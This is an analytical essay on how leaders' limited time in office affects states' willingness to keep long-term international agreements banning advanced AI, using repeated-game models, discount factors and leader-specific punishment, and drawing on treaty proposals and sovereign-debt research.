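# How short-serving leaders affect a state's patience in long-term agreements to restrain AI

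## The repeated game, the leaders who play it and the AI bans proposed

An international agreement to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to forgo, for years or decades, a technology that each could gain from building. *AI ban* here means any agreement between states that forbids or caps the development of general AI beyond a set level. Political scientists usually analyse such agreements with game theory. In the usual model, each state is one player, and it complies today because it wants its partner to comply tomorrow. An impatient player, one that puts little weight on the future, therefore has little reason to comply. But presidents, prime ministers and party secretaries make the decisions for states. Most of them will leave office long before a decades-long ban expires, and some may care much less about what happens after they go.

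### One round and many rounds

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two states have signed an AI ban. Each year, each state either complies or attempts a breakout, which is a secret or open return to forbidden AI development. A state that cheats while its partner complies gets the temptation payoff, T, and the partner gets the sucker's payoff, S. If both comply, each gets the reward, R, and if both cheat, each gets the punishment payoff, P. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith 2000) uses the standard values T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1.

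In a one-year game, a state gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying if its partner complies, or 2 by cheating and 1 by complying if its partner cheats. Both states therefore cheat and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both complied. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields) reason in the same way. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on such a moratorium, they grant that a mutual halt might leave states better off but argue that each state would still have an incentive to defect.

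Repetition changes the result, because a state can make its behaviour next year depend on what its partner does this year. The harshest way to do so is a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: comply until somebody cheats, then cheat forever. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one unit of benefit received a year from now. A higher δ means more patience. A state that always complies gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T this year and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance pays at least as well when

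R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard values, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 1/2. A state with δ = 0.9 would get 30 units from complying and 22 from cheating, so it complies. A state with δ = 0.4 would get 5 units from complying and about 5.3 from cheating, so it cheats.

The threshold of one half is easy to meet. A player with that discount factor would take 50 cents today over anything less than a dollar next year. A government that discounts the future at 5 percent a year has a δ of about 0.95. By the same inequality, it would turn down a one-time gain from cheating (T − R) of up to 20 times the yearly benefit of cooperation (R − P). If states were players of this sort, impatience would rarely break an agreement.

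The payoffs can change, however. McGillivray and Smith consider a year in which an outside shock raises the temptation payoff to 10, which increases that year's threshold to (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or 0.875. A party to an AI ban might face such a year if it found a much cheaper way to train a powerful system. The derivation also assumes that the injured partner can still retaliate, so a breakout quick enough to settle the contest before the partner could respond would go unpunished.

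Grim trigger is the harshest penalty in the game, so if it can't sustain cooperation between two states, no other strategy can. But under grim trigger, one misread signal ends cooperation for good. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in many other ways, including with milder or temporary punishments. Roughly, they can sustain almost any pattern of play that leaves each player better off than the worst outcome the other could force on it. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and two very patient states can also cheat each other forever. In the model of a US–Chinese pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), mutual racing remains an equilibrium even where cooperation is also one.

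Some advocates of a ban doubt that there is a real temptation to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the incentive to cheat illusory because everybody loses a race to superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If they are right and leaders know it, T is smaller than R, the threshold falls below zero, and even a wholly impatient leader complies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* claims only that self-interest favours a moratorium under certain conditions.

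These arguments matter for patience because a state needs patience only when its leader believes it would gain from a breakout, whether or not it would. That belief can change when the leader does. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Even if two frightened leaders signed a ban, a successor to either could see the same technology as a prize.

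### The state as a single player

The derivation gives the United States and China each one set of payoffs and one discount factor. Political scientists call this the unitary-actor assumption. Robert Axelrod's 1980s work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and his 1985 article with Robert Keohane, made the framework a standard way to think about cooperation between governments. It is appealing because two players and four payoffs are enough to produce a condition that anyone can check. It also yields usable generalisations, such as Axelrod and Keohane's point that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few. Gan draws on this point and observes that a pause between the two leading AI powers would have both features.

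Work on AI agreements has mostly kept the assumption that a state acts as a single player. Gan takes each country's payoffs as given and asks how much monitoring would deter a secret advance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests treating the most important nations as rational actors with quantifiable beliefs about the risks and benefits of AI. The assumption may do little harm when the question is about monitoring or treaty design. It can also be reasonably defended on substance. If each new leader wants what the last one wanted, and cares about the years after leaving office as much as the years in it, a change of leader changes nothing in the game and the state is in effect one long-lived player.

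Critics object to that picture on two grounds. The first is that many people share power at any given moment. Friedman makes this objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a response to Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Friedman says the plan imagines an alarmed president who picks a strategy and binds the country to it for a decade. But Congress controls legislation and appropriations, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, private companies own the data centres, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman counts these as obstacles to making a deal, but they might equally make a deal harder to break, so it is not obvious whether a divided government is less patient.

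The other complaint is that power changes hands over time. McGillivray and Smith argue that unitary-actor models explain poorly how states treat each other when a leader is replaced. After the Gulf War, for example, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because it had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq, and the estrangement lasted eight years. When King Hussein died in February 1999, the same states quickly offered money and trade to his son Abdullah, who made few if any substantial changes of policy. They behaved as if their quarrel had been with the king rather than the country. McGillivray and Smith call this evidence anecdotal, and the Gulf states may have had other reasons to make up by 1999. Still, a model that treats Jordan as a single unchanging player leaves out the king's death, which seems to have ended the dispute.

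### How long leaders last

The tenures of US and Chinese leaders matter most for an AI ban. The six US presidencies between January 1989 and January 2025 lasted six years on average. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama each served eight years and left at the constitutional limit. George H. W. Bush and Donald Trump, in his first term, lost reelection after four years. Joe Biden also served four years, having ended his campaign for a second term. The Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, so Trump, who won again in 2024, must leave in January 2029.

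China's leaders have served longer. Jiang Zemin became general secretary of the Communist Party in June 1989, after the party's elders removed Zhao Ziyang during the Tiananmen protests, and held the post for 13 years. Hu Jintao held it for ten, and Xi Jinping has held it since November 2012. In March 2018 China's legislature removed the constitution's limit of two consecutive presidential terms, and Xi began a third term as president in 2023. The post of general secretary, which carries more power, never had a formal term limit.

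That makes Xi's horizon longer than an American president's and its end harder to predict. He was born in June 1953 and would turn 87 in 2040. At most a small circle knows when or how he will leave power.

Time in office varies even more in other countries. Britain had six prime ministers between June 2016 and July 2024, and three of them were forced out by their own party without a general election. Vladimir Putin has led Russia, as president or prime minister, since the last day of 1999. The broad difference between regimes is how hard it is to remove a leader. McGillivray and Smith note that voters in a democracy can do it fairly easily, whereas ousting an authoritarian ruler often takes social unrest and possibly civil war. As a result, autocrats can survive disasters that would drive an elected politician from office. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after losing the Gulf War and through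 years of sanctions, while George H. W. Bush, who had won that war, lost office over a slight economic slowdown. An autocrat may leave through death, a coup, a foreign invasion or a managed succession, and the timing of few of these is known in advance.

### Three proposals and the elections they would cross

Proposals for an AI ban differ in how long these leaders and their successors would have to keep it in place. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Plan A schedules a five-year pause within a longer deal. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for dealing with the risk of human extinction from AI, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. For comparison, the table starts the 20-year plan in 2029, when Plan A's deal begins.

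| Proposal | Length | How it ends, or how a state gets out | US presidential elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited; potentially decades | Withdrawal over "extraordinary events" on 12 months' notice | Five in every 20 years |
| Plan A | Deal in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | Planned restart; destruction of newer computing hardware if the deal fails | 2032 and 2036, plus 2040 if the pause outlasts November |
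| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | A stable system of international oversight, then work on powerful AI under human control | Five, from 2032 to 2048 |

Scher and colleagues want a long halt because they think that making superintelligence safe is a hard technical problem of unknown size. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. Their draft therefore discourages withdrawal. During the year of notice, the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment under the supervision of the remaining parties. If it later tries to build superintelligence anyway, the others may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These terms reduce the incentive to leave openly, but they do less to deter a secret breakout because the cheater faces no penalty until somebody notices.

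The twelve-month notice period is short relative to a US presidential term, so a president who gives notice in the first three years of a term will still be in office when the withdrawal takes effect. The draft also calls for a review conference every three years, which would give every president who serves a full term at least one chance to reopen the question. Changing the articles, however, would take consensus on an executive council that would initially include the United States and China.

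Finke proposes an even shorter notice period of four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long and signatories should not have to stand still while an outsider catches up. Finke also recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed date, developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare in advance, and anyone who wants to influence the governments' decision knows when to press. How close the date falls to an election also matters to an elected leader.

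The AI Futures Project chose a shorter restraint for Plan A largely because it distrusts long ones. *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. The project also considered a full stop to AI progress, which it calls Plan S. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the project's judgment that even a well-implemented Plan S would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, gives the same reason for wanting to get the benefit of any deal within a decade or two. Expected political decay therefore already shapes the leading proposals, although none of these sources derives it from the incentives of the people in office.

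Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. The plan's restart date is not firm, because the pause can continue indefinitely if the problem of aligning AI with human intentions remains unsolved in 2040. If the deal breaks down, each side loses the computing capacity it has built since signing, either because its rival holds kill switches or because the new data centres are in third countries where the rival can reach them. Like the exit terms in Scher and colleagues' draft, this changes the payoffs so that cheating is less attractive to a leader with any given level of patience.

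It does not lengthen anyone's stay in office. In the interview, the American decision comes in 2028 or 2029. A president in the last full year of a final term would make it in 2028, while in 2029 it would be made by someone newly in office, who could serve until January 2037 at the latest. Even if re-elected, that president would be in office for only the first two years of the pause and would leave the other three to a successor. A 20-year ban that began in January 2029 would span the terms of at least three presidents, and more if any of them lost an election.

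Suppose the president who signs in 2029 wins again in 2032 and considers a breakout in 2036, the last full year in office. With the payoffs used earlier, complying yields 3 that year and cheating yields 4, and almost all of the punishment would come during the successor's years in office. A president who cared nothing about what happened after leaving office would cheat, however patient they were otherwise. One who cared about those later years as much as the years in office would face the original threshold and comply with any δ above 1/2. Most leaders presumably fall between the two, and the chance of losing office early makes those not yet in their last year less patient. How patient must the leader who decides be for a ban of 11 or 20 years to hold? If that leader is not patient enough, can voters who punish a broken promise, or officials who remain after the leader leaves, make up the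 difference?

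## Models of how the risk of losing office shortens a government's horizon

If a leader cares about an AI ban only while in office and has a chance q of staying in office each year, a one-unit benefit next year is worth δq to them today instead of δ, and the same benefit two years away is worth (δq)². The product δq is the leader's effective discount factor, which combines ordinary discounting, δ, with the chance of staying in office.

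Suppose a leader's annual discount factor, δ, is 0.97 and the chance of staying in office each year, q, is 0.8. The leader then stays for an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five years, which is a year less than the average for recent US presidencies. The effective discount factor, δq, is 0.776, so someone who would discount the future by about 3 percent a year as a private citizen discounts it by 29 percent a year as a leader.

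An effective discount factor of 0.776 is above the ordinary threshold of 1/2 but below the 0.875 needed in a year when the temptation payoff jumps to 10, so this leader keeps the ban only until such a year comes. To keep the ban even then, a leader with the same δ would need a q of at least 0.90, which means an average stay of ten years, and few elected leaders last that long.

Economists first studied this problem in government borrowing. Alesina and Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (1987) models governments with different spending priorities that alternate in office. In the model, debt is higher than a social planner would choose, and it rises with the disagreement between the two sides and with the chance that the current government will lose the next election. A government that borrows can spend on its own priorities now and leave repayment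 to a successor who would have spent the money differently. Persson and Svensson's *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (1989) finds that even a government that dislikes public spending may borrow heavily if it expects a freer-spending one to replace it, since the debt limits what its successor can spend.

The politicians in these models discount the future as citizens do, but they put less value on what happens while someone else is in office. The size of this difference is an open question, and it matters more than how long they stay in power.

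### Caring a little about the years after

Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, allow for any degree of concern. Let p_k be the chance that today's leader holds office k years from now. An outcome in that year counts in full if the leader is in office and counts α, the after-office weight, if not. The weight that the leader puts on year k is then

δ^k[p_k + (1 − p_k)α].

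With α = 1 this is δ^k, the weight that a citizen uses. With α = 0 and no way back into office, p_k is q^k and the weight is (δq)^k, which is the simple case above. (Furusawa and Lai's players are parties and their periods are terms of office, but the formula works equally well for a person and a year.)

To see what happens in between, divide the weight on year k + 1 by the weight on year k. The result is the effective discount factor between those two years:

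δ × [α + (1 − α)p_{k+1}] / [α + (1 − α)p_k].

With α = 0.2, δ still at 0.97 and q still at 0.8, the chance of holding office falls from 1 to 0.8 between this year and next, so the fraction is 0.84 and the discount factor is about 0.81. The chance of still being in office is 11 percent ten years out and 9 percent a year later. The fraction is then closer to 1, because most of the weight on both years comes from α, and the discount factor is 0.91. Twenty years out, the discount factor is 0.96, because the leader has almost certainly left office by then and an ex-leader discounts like a citizen.

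The leader therefore has present bias, which means that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and regret plans made now when the time comes to carry them out. Furusawa and Lai prove that a governing party in a two-party system always has this bias if α is below 1 and incumbency doesn't hurt a party's chances at the next election. The exception is the simple case at the start of this section, where α = 0 and the leader has no prospect of return. That leader is very impatient but never regrets a plan, because the discount factor from each year to the next is always δq.

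Present bias leads to delay. Suppose a policy costs c units once and then yields one unit every year. Furusawa and Lai show that a leader prefers starting it in a given year to starting it a year later only if the effective discount factor between those years is at least (c − 1)/c. If c is 7, the threshold is 0.857. Citizens should want the policy at once, since at δ = 0.97 the benefits are worth about 33 units to them. But the leader in the example has a discount factor of 0.81 for the coming year, and the year-to-year factor doesn't pass 0.857 until five years out, so the leader's ideal plan is to start in year five. If the same leader is still in office then, the calculation is the same and the leader will again want to wait five years.

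A leader who foresees endless delay may still start the policy now, because doing so is worth about 3 units to them, which is better than never starting. In Furusawa and Lai's two-party game, both parties act immediately if the cost is low, and neither ever acts if it is high. In between, a party may wait in the hope that its rival will act instead. Closing data centres or giving up a generation of chips is an upfront cost of this kind, so a leader might sincerely favour an AI ban but want it to start under another leader.

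### A long stay and a last stay

The chance of returning to office also matters. *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) models a small country whose government can default on its foreign debt or seize investors' capital. If it does either, investors can respond only by refusing to lend and investing as little as possible from then on. That threat gives the government a reason to keep its promise to repay debt and leave capital alone, and the same kind of threat supports an AI ban in the repeated game.

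In Aguiar and Amador's model, parties value a given amount of spending θ̃ times as much when they are in power. An incumbent discounts heavily between this year and next, but at the citizens' rate between two distant years, because today's incumbent is about as likely to be in power in year 50 as in year 51. The after-office weight α used here is 1/θ̃, the discount factor δ is their β, and the retention probability q is their p. (They use δ for an incumbent's advantage over an outsider in holding office next year, and q for an outsider's chance of getting in.)

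Aguiar and Amador describe two limiting cases. One is a "dictator for life" who puts no weight on what happens after losing power. In the common notation, α is 0, the dictator never returns to office, and the effective discount factor is δq in every year. The other is a benevolent government, for which α is 1 and the political distortion disappears.

Between these limits, political impatience slows the country's growth but doesn't keep it poor forever. If citizens discount at the world interest rate, investment eventually reaches its efficient level, because every incumbent, however much it wants to spend this year, is willing to support good behaviour in the distant future. As the country pays down its debt, it is less tempted to default. Under an AI ban, temptation may not shrink in this way, since better hardware and algorithms could make a breakout more attractive each year.

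A longer expected stay in office does not always make a government more patient. A party that alternates with one rival, each with an even chance of governing in any year, can be more patient than an autocrat who has a q of 0.9 and will never return once ousted. The party's average spell in office is two years and the autocrat's is ten, but the party expects to govern in half of all future years. If α is 0 and δ is 0.97 for both, the party values a permanent benefit of one unit a year at about 16 units, and the autocrat values it at about 7.

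Aguiar and Amador make the same point by comparing regions. Asia and Latin America change governments about equally often, but coups and other major changes are far more common in Latin America, so a politician there who loses power is less likely to get it back. In Africa, leaders change infrequently, but more than half of those changes have come through military coups.

Aguiar and Amador also associate a larger incumbency advantage with slower growth, because the bias then extends further into the future. That result doesn't carry over to a single decision about a breakout, where a more secure incumbent has slightly more to lose by cheating if its long-run share of power is unchanged. If the alternating party's chance of keeping office next year rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and it still governs half the time in the long run, the value it puts on the permanent benefit rises from about 16 to about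 18.

A government's patience also depends on whether the ruling party or its leader makes the decision. Furusawa and Lai argue that a dominant party has more reason to pay upfront costs, and they cite China, which had 649 kilometres of high-speed railway in 2008 and nearly 8,400 a few years later. The example is only suggestive, since cheap credit and easy land acquisition could also explain the railways. If the Chinese Communist Party decides whether to keep an AI ban, p_k stays near 1 for decades and the party is nearly as patient as a citizen. If Xi Jinping decides, p_k is the chance that one man in his seventies will still be in power.

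### How much patience a small after-office weight restores

Go back to the leader with δ = 0.97, q = 0.8 and no return to office. How much would this leader lose if the ban collapsed? Suppose that cooperation is worth one unit a year more than mutual defection, as it is with the standard payoffs. Adding up the weights on all future years gives

αδ/(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δq/(1 − δq).

The first term is the value of a share α of the benefit, calculated as if the leader would stay in office forever, and the second is the value of the rest, counted only until the leader leaves. The equivalent discount factor is the constant discount factor that gives a permanent stream of cooperation the same value as the leader's changing rates do. If the sum above is V, it equals V/(1 + V).

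| After-office weight (α) | Value of future cooperation (V) | Equivalent discount factor | Highest temptation payoff (T) resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.46 | 0.78 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 9.24 | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.9 | 0.95 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 32.3 | 0.97 | 35.3 |

The last column keeps R at 3 and P at 2, so the leader complies as long as T is no more than 3 + V. When T jumps to 10, a leader who cares nothing about the years after leaving office stops complying, but one who cares a fifth as much about those years as about the years in office still complies. An α of about 0.12 would be enough to keep the leader complying.

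A modest after-office weight restores much of the lost patience. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 has the same effect on this leader as lengthening the average stay from five years to 14, and an α of 0.5 is equivalent to an average stay of 42 years. No plausible constitutional reform would lengthen tenure that much. The effect is large because most of the benefit arrives after the leader has left. Of the 32.3 units that cooperation is worth to a citizen, only about 3.5 fall in the leader's expected time in office. An α of 0.2 adds one-fifth of the remaining 28.9, or about 5.8 units, which is more than the leader expects to receive while in office.

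This result depends on a high δ and a long agreement. At a δ of 0.9, an α of 0.2 raises the equivalent discount factor only from 0.72 to 0.79. If the benefits of the ban stop after 20 years, V at the original δ falls from 9.2 to 5.7, and the leader with an α of 0.2 can no longer resist a temptation payoff of 10.

The calculation also assumes that later leaders would keep the ban if this one did. A leader who expects the next one to break it anyway has much less to lose by cheating. The value of office, Ψ, cancels out because q is the same whether the leader complies or cheats, but it would matter if voters punished cheating.

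In *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) give a formula for replacing a schedule of changing discount rates with a single equivalent discount factor. It applies to players who discount by δ each period and also multiply every payoff after the present by an extra factor, β, which is less than 1. The equivalent factor, which theance paper terms the effective discount factor, is βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). Aguiar and Amador's incumbents discount in this way exactly if incumbency gives no advantage at the next election, and approximately otherwise.

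Chade and colleagues show that in the prisoner's dilemma, increasing either β or δ never removes an outcome that the players could already sustain. In some other games, more patience can rule out some low payoffs. The punishment for deviating stays the same, but it still leaves the player some future benefit, and a more patient player values that benefit too much to accept so low a payoff. They also prove that players with the constant equivalent discount factor can sustain every outcome that present-biased players can, and sometimes others too. The equivalent discount factor therefore gives the right answer for grim trigger with a steady stream of benefits, as in the table, but it may overstate what the two sides can sustain in a deal where they take turns making sacrifices.

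### A fixed last term and a constant risk of removal

A prime minister whose party could revolt at any time faces a roughly constant yearly risk of losing office, while a second-term US president has a known departure date. A leader's patience is the same in every year in office if q is constant, but it falls as a known departure date approaches. The next table gives equivalent discount factors for a leader who is certain to stay until a fixed date and then leave, again with a δ of 0.97.

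| Years in office left after this one | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

When α is 0, cooperation is even harder to sustain than the first column suggests. The leader will cheat in the last year of the term whatever the partner does. The partner can work this out and will cheat that year too. Good behaviour in the second-to-last year then earns nothing, so the leader cheats in that year as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A constant risk of removal doesn't have this effect, because there is always some chance of another year.

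A small α prevents the unravelling. In the last year the whole future is worth αδ/(1 − δ), or 32.3α, and with the standard payoffs the leader complies if that is at least 1, which requires an α of about 0.03. The president considering a breakout in 2036 would need to give the years after leaving office only 3 percent as much weight as the years in it. If T jumped to 10 that year, the required α would rise to about 0.22.

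### What debt models imply about real governments

Economists who study sovereign default have made the most careful attempts to quantify political impatience. Standard models of a government that borrows abroad can reproduce the debts of emerging economies only if the government is extraordinarily impatient. Alfaro and Kanczuk (2017), in *Fiscal Rules and Sovereign Default*, report that earlier models, including their own, used yearly discount factors between 0.40 and 0.80.

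In *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk* (2017), Chatterjee and Eyigungor asked whether turnover could explain the apparent impatience of governments in Mexico, Peru and Turkey. They first fitted a model with a single ruler who never faces an election. To match each country's debt and the extra interest its lenders charge for the risk of default, the ruler had to discount the future by 17.4 percent a year in Mexico, 11.5 percent in Peru and 20.2 percent in Turkey. They then added a second politician, elections every four years on average and an even chance of defeat in each. With these additions, a discount rate of 5.1 percent fitted all three countries.

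In their full model, the odds of re-election rise and fall with economic growth. The after-office weight α that best fits the data is 0.16 for Mexico, 0.23 for Turkey and 0.66 for Peru. If the estimate for Mexico is right, its leaders' α is slightly below the 0.2 in the example above.

But Chatterjee and Eyigungor chose these weights to make the model reproduce the interest that lenders charged, rather than observing them directly. They gave all three countries the same election schedule and the same average stay in office, so the gap between 0.16 and 0.66 probably reflects other differences between the countries as well as what their politicians care about. They also found that the model with an even chance of defeat performed almost identically to the model with an impatient ruler who never faces an election, so the data fit impatience caused by turnover and impatience from some other cause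 equally well.

Better evidence for the effect of turnover comes from changes over time. In the full model, a leader who feels safe discounts the future as a citizen does, while a Mexican leader who sees an even chance of losing the next election discounts the coming year by about 17 percent. When Chatterjee and Eyigungor let the odds of re-election vary, the standard deviation of Mexico's interest premium in the model rose from 0.66 to 1.70 percentage points, much closer to the 2.50 in the data. Turkey's rose from 0.90 to 1.59, against 2.20 in the data. The model already produced too much variation for Peru, and the change added more. If the mechanism is real, the same leader might be patient enough to keep an AI ban during a boom but not during a slump.

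A short horizon can discourage a leader from breaking a promise. Chatterjee and Eyigungor point out that the costs of defaulting on debt come at once, while much of the benefit comes years later, after the country can borrow again. A leader who expects to lose office therefore has less reason to default than one who expects to stay, which may explain why unpopular governments often put off default and their successors then carry it out. Likewise, a secret AI programme that needs five years to produce anything useful would have little appeal for a leader with one year left, so the danger comes from a breakout that pays off quickly.

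Alfaro and Kanczuk reached realistic debt levels for Brazil with an annual discount factor δ of 0.90 and an extra factor β of 0.70 applied to everything after the present year. Chade and colleagues' formula gives an equivalent discount factor of 0.86, so the government in this model is far more patient than the earlier models required. The result shows that moderate present bias is enough to explain heavy borrowing. But Alfaro and Kanczuk took β from research on household saving and justify it mainly by the difficulty of combining citizens' different preferences into one policy, so it doesn't measure what elections do to a leader.

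### Why a leader might care about later years

These estimates may understate α for an AI ban. Aguiar and Amador offer three reasons why politicians prefer spending to happen while they are in power: they disagree with their rivals about what to buy, they can steer some of the money to themselves or their supporters, or holding office changes how they see the trade-off. The first two are about money, which a successor can redirect. If the main benefit of a ban is that nobody loses control of a superintelligence, a successor can't redirect that benefit, and a former leader enjoys it as much as anyone, possibly for another 25 years if they leave office at 60.

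Family can also raise α, since a leader may care about the world their children and grandchildren will live in. Party loyalty can raise it too. A president who can't run again may still want the party to win, and the party is much more likely than the president to govern in 2045. But party loyalty can lower α if the other side is likely to govern next, because a partisan may see little point in preserving an agreement that a rival will take credit for.

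It is harder to tell whether policy conviction and concern for legacy make a leader more or less likely to cheat. The table of after-office weights assumes that cheating brings a gain for one year and a loss in every later year. If a leader believes instead that a breakout would give the country a lasting lead, the after-office weight α multiplies that lasting gain too. A president who hoped to be remembered for winning the AI race could have an α close to 1 and cheat because of it. A high α makes a leader more likely to keep a ban only if the leader also believes that the country would be worse off in the long run without it.

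Present bias may also make leaders more willing to sign a treaty. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model environmental agreements between governments that want their successors to behave sustainably but would rather not do so themselves. A treaty that takes effect next year suits such a government because it binds the successor. The bias grows with the chance of losing power and with how much more a party values money when it controls the spending. A moderate bias can even improve compliance, since a leader who expects successors to pollute too much would lose more if the treaty collapsed. A very strong bias causes the treaty to fail, because the punishment for violating it comes too late to deter the leader.

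Present bias enlarges a coalition most where the problem is mostly domestic. In the standard model without present bias, no more than three countries join an agreement that makes each take full account of the harm it does to the others. With a bias factor β of 0.7, Harstad and Kessler's formula allows a coalition of nine if a unit of pollution does a tenth as much damage in each other country as it does at home. The limit is still three if the damage is equal in every country, which is how they describe climate change. The risk that a superintelligence escapes human control is closer to climate change than to a polluted lake. Leaders' wish to bind their successors might help bring the United States and China to sign, but in this model it wouldn't bring in many others.

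## Models in which voters and successors hold short-serving leaders to an agreement

If a leader would lose the job for cheating on an AI ban, the value of office, Ψ, becomes a reason to comply, and for most politicians a strong one. Several formal models use this idea to show that states run by short-serving leaders can cooperate at least as well as states run by permanent rulers.

### Punishing the leader and forgiving the country

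McGillivray and Smith proposed that a state should use leader-specific punishment, refusing to cooperate with a leader who cheated but resuming cooperation with a successor. In their model, a leader gets Ψ for each year in office on top of the policy payoffs. At the end of each year, citizens can keep their leader or install a new one, which reduces their payoff by a one-time amount, K. K is small where citizens can remove a leader through an election and large where they need an uprising.

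Suppose a leader has just cheated. If citizens keep the leader, the partner never cooperates with them again, and citizens get P in every future year, which is worth δP/(1 − δ). If they replace the leader, they pay K and get R in every future year. They therefore replace the leader when

K ≤ (R − P)δ/(1 − δ).

With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.97, citizens would accept a loss of up to 32 times the yearly benefit of cooperation to remove a leader who cheats, if that leader would otherwise rule forever. If the leader has only an 80 percent chance of surviving each year, citizens can wait for the leader to die or lose office, and the most they would accept falls to about 3.5 times the yearly benefit. The loss from voting is smaller than that, but the loss from impeaching a president or overthrowing a dictator might not be.

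A leader who expects removal compares two streams of payoffs. Complying yields R + Ψ every year. Cheating yields T + Ψ this year and then R every year as a private citizen, because the successor restores cooperation. The policy payoffs differ only in the first year, so the leader weighs a one-time gain of T − R against the lost years in office, which are worth δΨ/(1 − δ). Compliance pays when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + Ψ).

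With T − R = 1 and Ψ = 4, the threshold is 0.2, compared with 0.5 under grim trigger, in which the partner punishes the whole country. If Ψ is 10, the threshold falls to 0.09. Leader-specific punishment works better than grim trigger whenever Ψ is larger than R − P, that is, when the leader values a year in office more than a year of cooperation. McGillivray and Smith think this is true of nearly all politicians. The exception might be a leader who thinks an AI ban prevents human extinction, but that leader would comply without a threat.

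Citizens in this model have the same policy preferences as their leader, so a breach that tempts the leader tempts them too. They may even end up better off if the leader cheats and is then replaced. They still replace the leader, because that is the only way to restore cooperation. McGillivray and Smith therefore derive an audience cost, the domestic political penalty a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment, which most earlier models had assumed. They suggest John Major's British government as a possible example. After it left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992, its support fell by about 15 percent and never recovered, even though the economy was buoyant. However, currency traders had forced Britain out, so voters may have punished incompetence rather than a broken promise.

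The threat of leader-specific punishment is also more believable than that of grim trigger. Once grim trigger has ended cooperation, both states would gain by agreeing to start again, and a leader who foresees this has less to fear from cheating. Leader-specific punishment already allows cooperation to resume, but only after the leader who cheated has left office.

### When the leader might lose office anyway

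Leaders can lose office however well they behave. If a complying leader keeps the job each year with probability q, future office is worth δqΨ/(1 − δq), and the condition for compliance becomes

δq ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + Ψ).

The next table uses δ = 0.97, R = 3 and P = 2. The middle column shows the highest temptation payoff that a leader resists if the partner punishes the country and the leader's after-office weight, α, is 0. The last column shows the highest payoff resisted under leader-specific punishment, with Ψ = 4 and α = 1. The threat of this punishment is at least as strong for a leader with a lower α.

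| Retention probability (q) | Highest T resisted, country punished | Highest T resisted, leader punished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 30.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The result holds even with a good deal of ordinary political risk. In a year when T jumps to 10, a leader who would lose office for cheating needs a q of only 0.66, or an average stay of three years. When only the agreement is at stake, the leader needs an average stay of ten years.

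Leader-specific punishment fails in a leader's last year in office, when q is 0. The leader then has no future office to lose, so no discount factor makes them comply. This punishment is worse than grim trigger in this case, because a departing president who breaks an AI ban gets T now and then also benefits when the partner forgives the successor and resumes cooperation. Even a president with an α of 1 would cheat. If the partner threatens to punish the country instead, an α of about 0.03 is enough to prevent cheating at the standard payoffs. China would therefore do better to tell a second-term American president that it will hold the next one responsible too.

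### Changing temptations and imperfect monitoring

In the original model, the threat of removal makes cooperation easier only if citizens can remove both leaders. If they can't remove one, that leader faces the ordinary patience threshold, and the pair cooperates no more easily than two states that act as single players. An agreement between the United States and China would then lack this advantage, because Chinese citizens can't vote out their leader.

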